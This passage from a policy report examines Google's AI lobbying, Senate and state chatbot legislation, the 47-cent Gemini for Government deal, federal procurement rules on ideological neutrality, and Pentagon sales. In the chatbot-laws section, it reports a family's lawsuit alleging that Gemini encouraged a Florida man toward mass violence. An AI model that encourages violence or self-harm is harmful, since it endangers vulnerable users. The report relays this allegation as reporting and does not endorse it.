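By September, senators were considering stricter legislation. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays Reuters' reporting.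 The senators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models advanced enough to fall under the bill. Google would get the preemption it wanted, but the government would also gain the power to block releases, which Google had not wanted in 2025.

Google does not appear to have endorsed the House draft, the FRONTIER Act or the Senate talks. Three weeks after the House draft, it published its own plan in a white paper. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* described how Google's industry-funded regulator, the "frontier AI regulatory organization", would work. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Any company that had developed a frontier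 model would become a member. Google accepted the threshold in other regulations, 10^26 computing operations in training, as an initial test for a frontier model until experts could replace it with a measure of dangerous abilities.

Members would publish their safety frameworks and hire outside auditors each year to check compliance. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a company would have to attest to the organization that it had followed its framework. The auditors' reports would stay confidential. It is hard to tell how binding Google meant this to be. The white paper said the bodies Google modeled the organization on "write and enforce binding rules", but Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, wrote of "voluntary audits".

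Google also wrote that it had supported state legislation requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, without naming the laws. This support is in tension with its March 2025 position, because a federal law of the kind it requested then would have overridden such state laws. Google still thought that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security, but it did not call outright for preemption. It may have changed its mind about state regulation, or it may have found these particular laws easy to comply with. The second explanation seems more likely, since Google noted that most frontier labs already had such frameworks.

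Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar plan on 14 July for a standards body modeled on FINRA. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same model, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations. Fortune (2026) reported that even Sacks saw merit in Hassabis's idea and preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

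In September Hassabis went further and backed a call by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for a slowdown in AI development, according to Axios. His support does not commit Google's lobbyists to anything, and it is at odds with the tone of the March submission, in which Google complained that policymakers paid too much attention to risk. It is more consistent with Google's request for preemption, since a single state would struggle to slow all the leading labs at once and Google's case for one national rule never depended on the rule being lax.

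Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, Democrats won both chambers and a majority of governorships. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that states may now move faster than Congress. A Democratic Congress could still preempt state AI laws, but probably only with heavier federal duties than Google proposed in 2025.

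### Chatbot laws in the states

While Congress argued, Google was helping to shape state laws on chatbots. Trump's exception for child safety had left state legislators free to regulate them, and parents had told legislators of children who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on "companion chatbots" (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*).

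Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compares bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho that closely resembled an Oregon law passed in March 2026. The bills typically required chatbots to remind users that they are not human and to prevent outputs that prompt suicidal thoughts. But all except Georgia's exempted chatbots that form part of another service, which could let Google and Meta escape the rules. The bills also restricted lawsuits by victims, in some cases leaving enforcement entirely to the state attorney general. The extra protections for children applied only under narrow conditions. Arizona's bill, for example, required the child to be an account holder, so it might not protect a child using a chatbot without an account.

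Google had voiced support for the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The company did not answer Transformer's questions about its role. An official of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that includes Google, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". The group itself objected to the provisions on minors, arguing that Hawaii's could force companies to verify users' ages or collect too much data about their behavior.

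In September, NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) described Google as central to this effort. NPR found that some of the laws enacted in 2026 would exempt most popular chatbots. Google had a direct interest in who could sue, because in March the family of a Florida man who died by suicide had sued it, alleging that Gemini had encouraged him to commit mass violence. Google replied that AI models are "not perfect" and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline.

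None of this strictly contradicts Google's March 2025 request, which was mainly about frontier models, while the chatbot bills regulate a consumer product. Similar bills in many states would give Google some of the uniformity it wanted without waiting for Congress. In its June white paper, Google also asked for federal chatbot rules, including disclaimers, limits on romantic content and a protocol for users who mention self-harm. But Google's desire for uniform rules cannot explain the exemption for chatbots inside larger services, because the bills would be just as uniform without it.

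## Gemini for Government and the terms of selling AI to federal agencies

In March 2025 Google also asked the federal government to buy AI faster, a request that GSA could act on without Congress. Within six months Google had agreed with GSA first to cut the price of its office software and then to supply Gemini for $0.47 per agency. The sales exposed Google to new rules on the political content of AI models.

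### OneGov and the two agreements

Federal agencies have usually bought software separately and through resellers, so the government rarely bargained as a single buyer. GSA announced OneGov on 29 April 2025 to deal directly with software makers, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Announces "OneGov Strategy" to Further Administration's Focus on Commercial Acquisitions* (2025). GSA negotiates one price for the whole government, and each agency decides what to order. MeriTalk reported that by late August GSA had agreements with nine companies, including Oracle, Adobe and Salesforce.

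Google's first agreement took effect on 10 April, before GSA had announced the program. Google took 71% off the price of Workspace, its suite of email and office software, for every agency until 30 September. Google estimated the discount could save agencies up to $2 billion over three years, according to Washington Technology's *Google, GSA agree to major governmentwide software discount* (2025). Savings on that scale would require many agencies to switch to Workspace. TechSpot described the discount as a push to expand Google's federal business in a market where Microsoft was a major supplier.

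The Gemini agreement followed on 21 August 2025. Besides the models, Gemini for Government included search across an agency's own files, image and video generation, and NotebookLM, a tool that answers questions about documents a user supplies. It also included ready-made agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps, and employees could build their own.

Google's cloud products had authorization at "High", the strictest level of FedRAMP, the program that checks whether cloud services are secure enough for agencies. According to TechSpot, Gemini was the first AI assistant to reach that level, which gave Google an advantage with agencies that handle sensitive data. The authorization covers data security, not the accuracy of Gemini's answers.

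### A price of 47 cents

At $0.47 per agency, Google would collect $47 from a hundred agencies. OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced a $1 price earlier that month, and undercutting a $1 price by 53 cents can only have mattered for publicity. Later reports give Anthropic's price as $1 per user, which would come to $50,000 in a department with 50,000 users.

Google must therefore have expected its return from somewhere else, most obviously from renewals at higher prices once employees relied on the tools. Its competitors have already moved in that direction. In September 2026 OpenAI agreed to a new deal through 2028 that charges by consumption (Will, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, 2026). Anthropic followed in October with a 40% discount on usage (Wilkinson, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026).

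Google could also earn money from cloud services while the nominal price lasted, because the agreement gave agencies only 20% off the list price of Google's own cloud services. In *Introducing 'Gemini for Government'* (Dahut, 2025), Karen Dahut, the head of Google's public sector business, mentioned further security products at discounted prices. She also noted that the package works with Vertex AI, the Google Cloud platform on which agencies can adapt their own models.

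How much goodwill Google gained is harder to measure. Dahut presented the package as support for "President Trump's AI Action Plan", and it gave GSA a success to announce four weeks after the plan came out. But OpenAI and Anthropic had given GSA much the same thing, so the package may have done little more than put Google on equal terms with them.

### Lock-in

The usual objection to such offers is that an agency can pay little to start but a lot to leave. An agency that has built agents on Google's platform, connected them to its databases and trained its staff to use them would have to redo much of that work to leave. In July 2026 Google, whose Gemini is a closed model, joined more than 230 companies in signing a letter that defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The letter contained a version of the same objection, that users of closed models risk lock-in to a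 single provider, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

GSA replied that it keeps several suppliers. Josh Gruenbaum, who ran its purchasing arm, said in GSA's announcement that the Gemini offer would give agencies "vital flexibility" and preserve their options. Agencies could buy Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT through the same GSA schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated prices, according to Washington Technology's *GSA, Google reach agreement on Gemini availability and pricing*. Claude and ChatGPT each cost $1 per agency, so an agency could have tried all three products for $2.47.

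This is a good answer for chatbots. An employee who drafts letters with Gemini can probably learn to do it with Claude in an afternoon, and competition seems to restrain prices at renewal, since Anthropic's October terms have no minimum purchase. The answer is weaker for agents, because listing other suppliers in the catalog does not move an agency's work to their platforms. Dahut wrote that agencies could use agents built by other companies on Google's platform. That makes it easier to add outside tools, but it may not make it easier for an agency to move its own agents elsewhere.

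### What Google had asked for in March

In its March submission, Google asked for "multi-vendor, interoperable AI solutions". It wanted agencies to be able to move data between clouds and the government to require open data standards in all its cloud systems. It also asked for faster FedRAMP authorizations and for agencies to accept each other's security approvals. It urged the government to reduce its "reliance on insecure legacy vendors" and consider measures against "anticompetitive licensing and bundling practices", obviously referring to Microsoft, though it named no company.

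OneGov gave Google a multi-vendor arrangement, at least in the sense that the catalog includes several AI companies. A price agreement does not by itself make their systems work together.

Gemini for Government also bundles search, video generation, agents and other products, including security tools, for 47 cents. A company that sells only enterprise search, for example, cannot match that offer. Google could answer that bundling is harmful when a supplier ties a new product to one that customers cannot do without, and that few agencies depended on Google in 2025. That distinction is fair, but it will weaken if Gemini succeeds and more agencies come to depend on Google.

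### When the offer ends

Accounts of the original agreement give different end dates. GSA called the offer "valid through 2026", while Dahut wrote that the price was for a year. *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov*, a page by the reseller Carahsoft, gives 30 September 2026. GSA probably meant the government's 2026 fiscal year, which ended that day, and Dahut seems to have rounded thirteen months down to a year. The September date also fits *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month* (Robles, 2026), which reported on 17 September that Gemini was the only OneGov deal still due to expire that month.

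Google then extended the offer to 15 November. It lapsed that day, and two days later GSA's website showed a new end date of 28 February 2027, according to Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026). Google refused to comment. It appears to have kept its nominal price, although OpenAI and Anthropic now charge for usage. Google may still be negotiating a price for usage, or it may want more agencies to depend on Gemini before it charges them more.

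### Use and savings

Google and GSA have announced agreements, and Google, as the seller, has given examples of agencies using Gemini, but these do not establish how many federal employees use it. At a Google conference in Washington on 20 October 2026, Dahut said that Gemini had "powered flight readiness and astronaut safety" for the Artemis II Moon mission. Google also introduced Gemini for government services, a set of agents for tasks such as procurement, checking compliance and processing documents. The Department of Health and Human Services was already using it, according to *Google launches Gemini for government services as new 'agentic solution'* (Will, 2026).

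Google also became a technology partner for America.gov, a site launched in September 2026 to help the public find federal services. Kelly (2026), in *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov*, said the aim was to use Gemini to help 100 million people.

GSA said in September 2026 that OneGov had saved nearly $1.7 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees. That is about $400 per employee. The federal civilian workforce and active-duty military together total roughly 3.5 million people, so GSA was probably counting everyone who could have access to the tools rather than everyone who used them.

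The savings are probably the difference between list prices and what agencies paid. If so, an agency that pays 47 cents for Gemini is counted as saving nearly the whole list price, even if it would never have bought Gemini at that price. The figure would then measure total discounts across all suppliers, and federal spending may not have fallen.

At the October conference, GSA's administrator, Ed Forst, said "we" were close to having saved a million hours of work in his first year. It is unclear whether he meant GSA or the whole government. A million hours spread over 3.5 million employees is about 17 minutes each.

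### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, the day of the AI Action Plan, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Its preamble plainly alludes to Gemini's image failure of 2024. The order sets two principles for the large language models that agencies buy, which Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, quotes:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty.
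- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Under the exception in the second principle, a supplier can comply by disclosing its model's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), specifications or test results. The order directs agencies to avoid demanding the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) where practicable.

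The White House budget office turned this into purchasing guidance in December 2025. It told agencies to obtain at least a supplier's acceptable-use policy, technical documentation on the model, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad answers. In October 2026 the Pentagon gave its buyers templates for requesting such material and told them that compliance was mandatory. The Pentagon expected companies closer to a model's original developer to have more information, which would apply to Google because it both develops and sells Gemini.

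Critics saw the order as pressure on companies to censor themselves. Jim Secreto, a former official in Biden's Commerce Department, told the Associated Press that Trump was taking a "softer but still coercive route" than China by using contracts as leverage. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, called the order "pretty light touch". He argued that it did not require or forbid any particular output and asked companies only to disclose how they deliberately steered their models, according to the Associated Press story in The Star.

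Chilson has the better reading of the text, but Secreto is addressing how companies will act when an official can decide that an answer is ideological. Careful wording does not remove their incentive to be cautious, and Google has more reason for caution than most after the quarrel over Gemini's images.

Google did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the order in July 2025. OpenAI said it believed ChatGPT already met the requirements. Google announced the Gemini agreement 29 days after Trump signed the order, so the order's principles did not deter it from selling.

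### GSA's contract clause

In 2026 GSA drafted a standard clause for AI contracts, partly to carry out Trump's order. The draft conflicted with Google's March 2025 request that agencies avoid "unique compliance or procurement requirements just because a system includes AI components".

The June draft drew more than 75 comments. Many objections concerned responsibility for models that pass through several companies. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, did not want to be responsible for systems it could not control and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected that publishers of open models would have duties over government data they never received. Google had a stake in both complaints because it publishes open-weight models and lets agencies run other companies' agents on its platform. The letter Google signed in July, which Nvidia cited in its comment, defended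 open-weight models but was not about political neutrality.

GSA made several concessions in the version that took effect on 19 October. It dropped the ban on building in partisan judgments and most references to "unbiased AI principles". Suppliers must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make their models accurate and objective, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. They must also report within seven days any material change that makes a model notably more biased, less safe or less truthful. This reporting requirement could be a burden for Google, which updates its models often.

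GSA kept considerable power for the government. Agencies may test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause does not seem to define, and may suspend a model at any time. In the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the supplier fixed the problem. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the retreat on the principles with "Hallelujah". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter version would do much less harm but could still let an official "attempt to force the hand of a vendor" (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

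The changes therefore support Chilson's view of the written duties and Secreto's view of the leverage. The financial penalty is small. If the government ends a contract for cause, GSA capped what the supplier owes for removing a model at 25% of the order, which is less than 12 cents on an order for the 47-cent package alone. Suspension would hurt Google far more, because it would put later renewals and cloud sales at risk.

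GSA also planned to add the clause in November to the schedule through which agencies buy Gemini, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, another alert by Wiley. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service where it applies, so Google could not use its standard commercial terms to avoid it.

### Military sales

In 2018, after staff protested against its work on a Pentagon drone program, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that pledge from its AI Principles in February 2025, about two weeks after Trump took office. The timing suggests a political motive, but Google also had a commercial one, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already moved into defense work in 2024.

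In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In December 2025 it put Gemini for Government on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for military and civilian staff.

Another agreement with the Pentagon in 2026 set off a new staff protest. In June a Google director resigned over the company's military AI contracts, saying that management had "lost its moral compass", according to *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026). Google carried on selling, whereas in 2018 it had responded to the protests by letting the drone contract lapse. At the October conference Dahut said that Gemini was being used across the Defense Department, and the Pentagon's head of acquisition joined her on stage.
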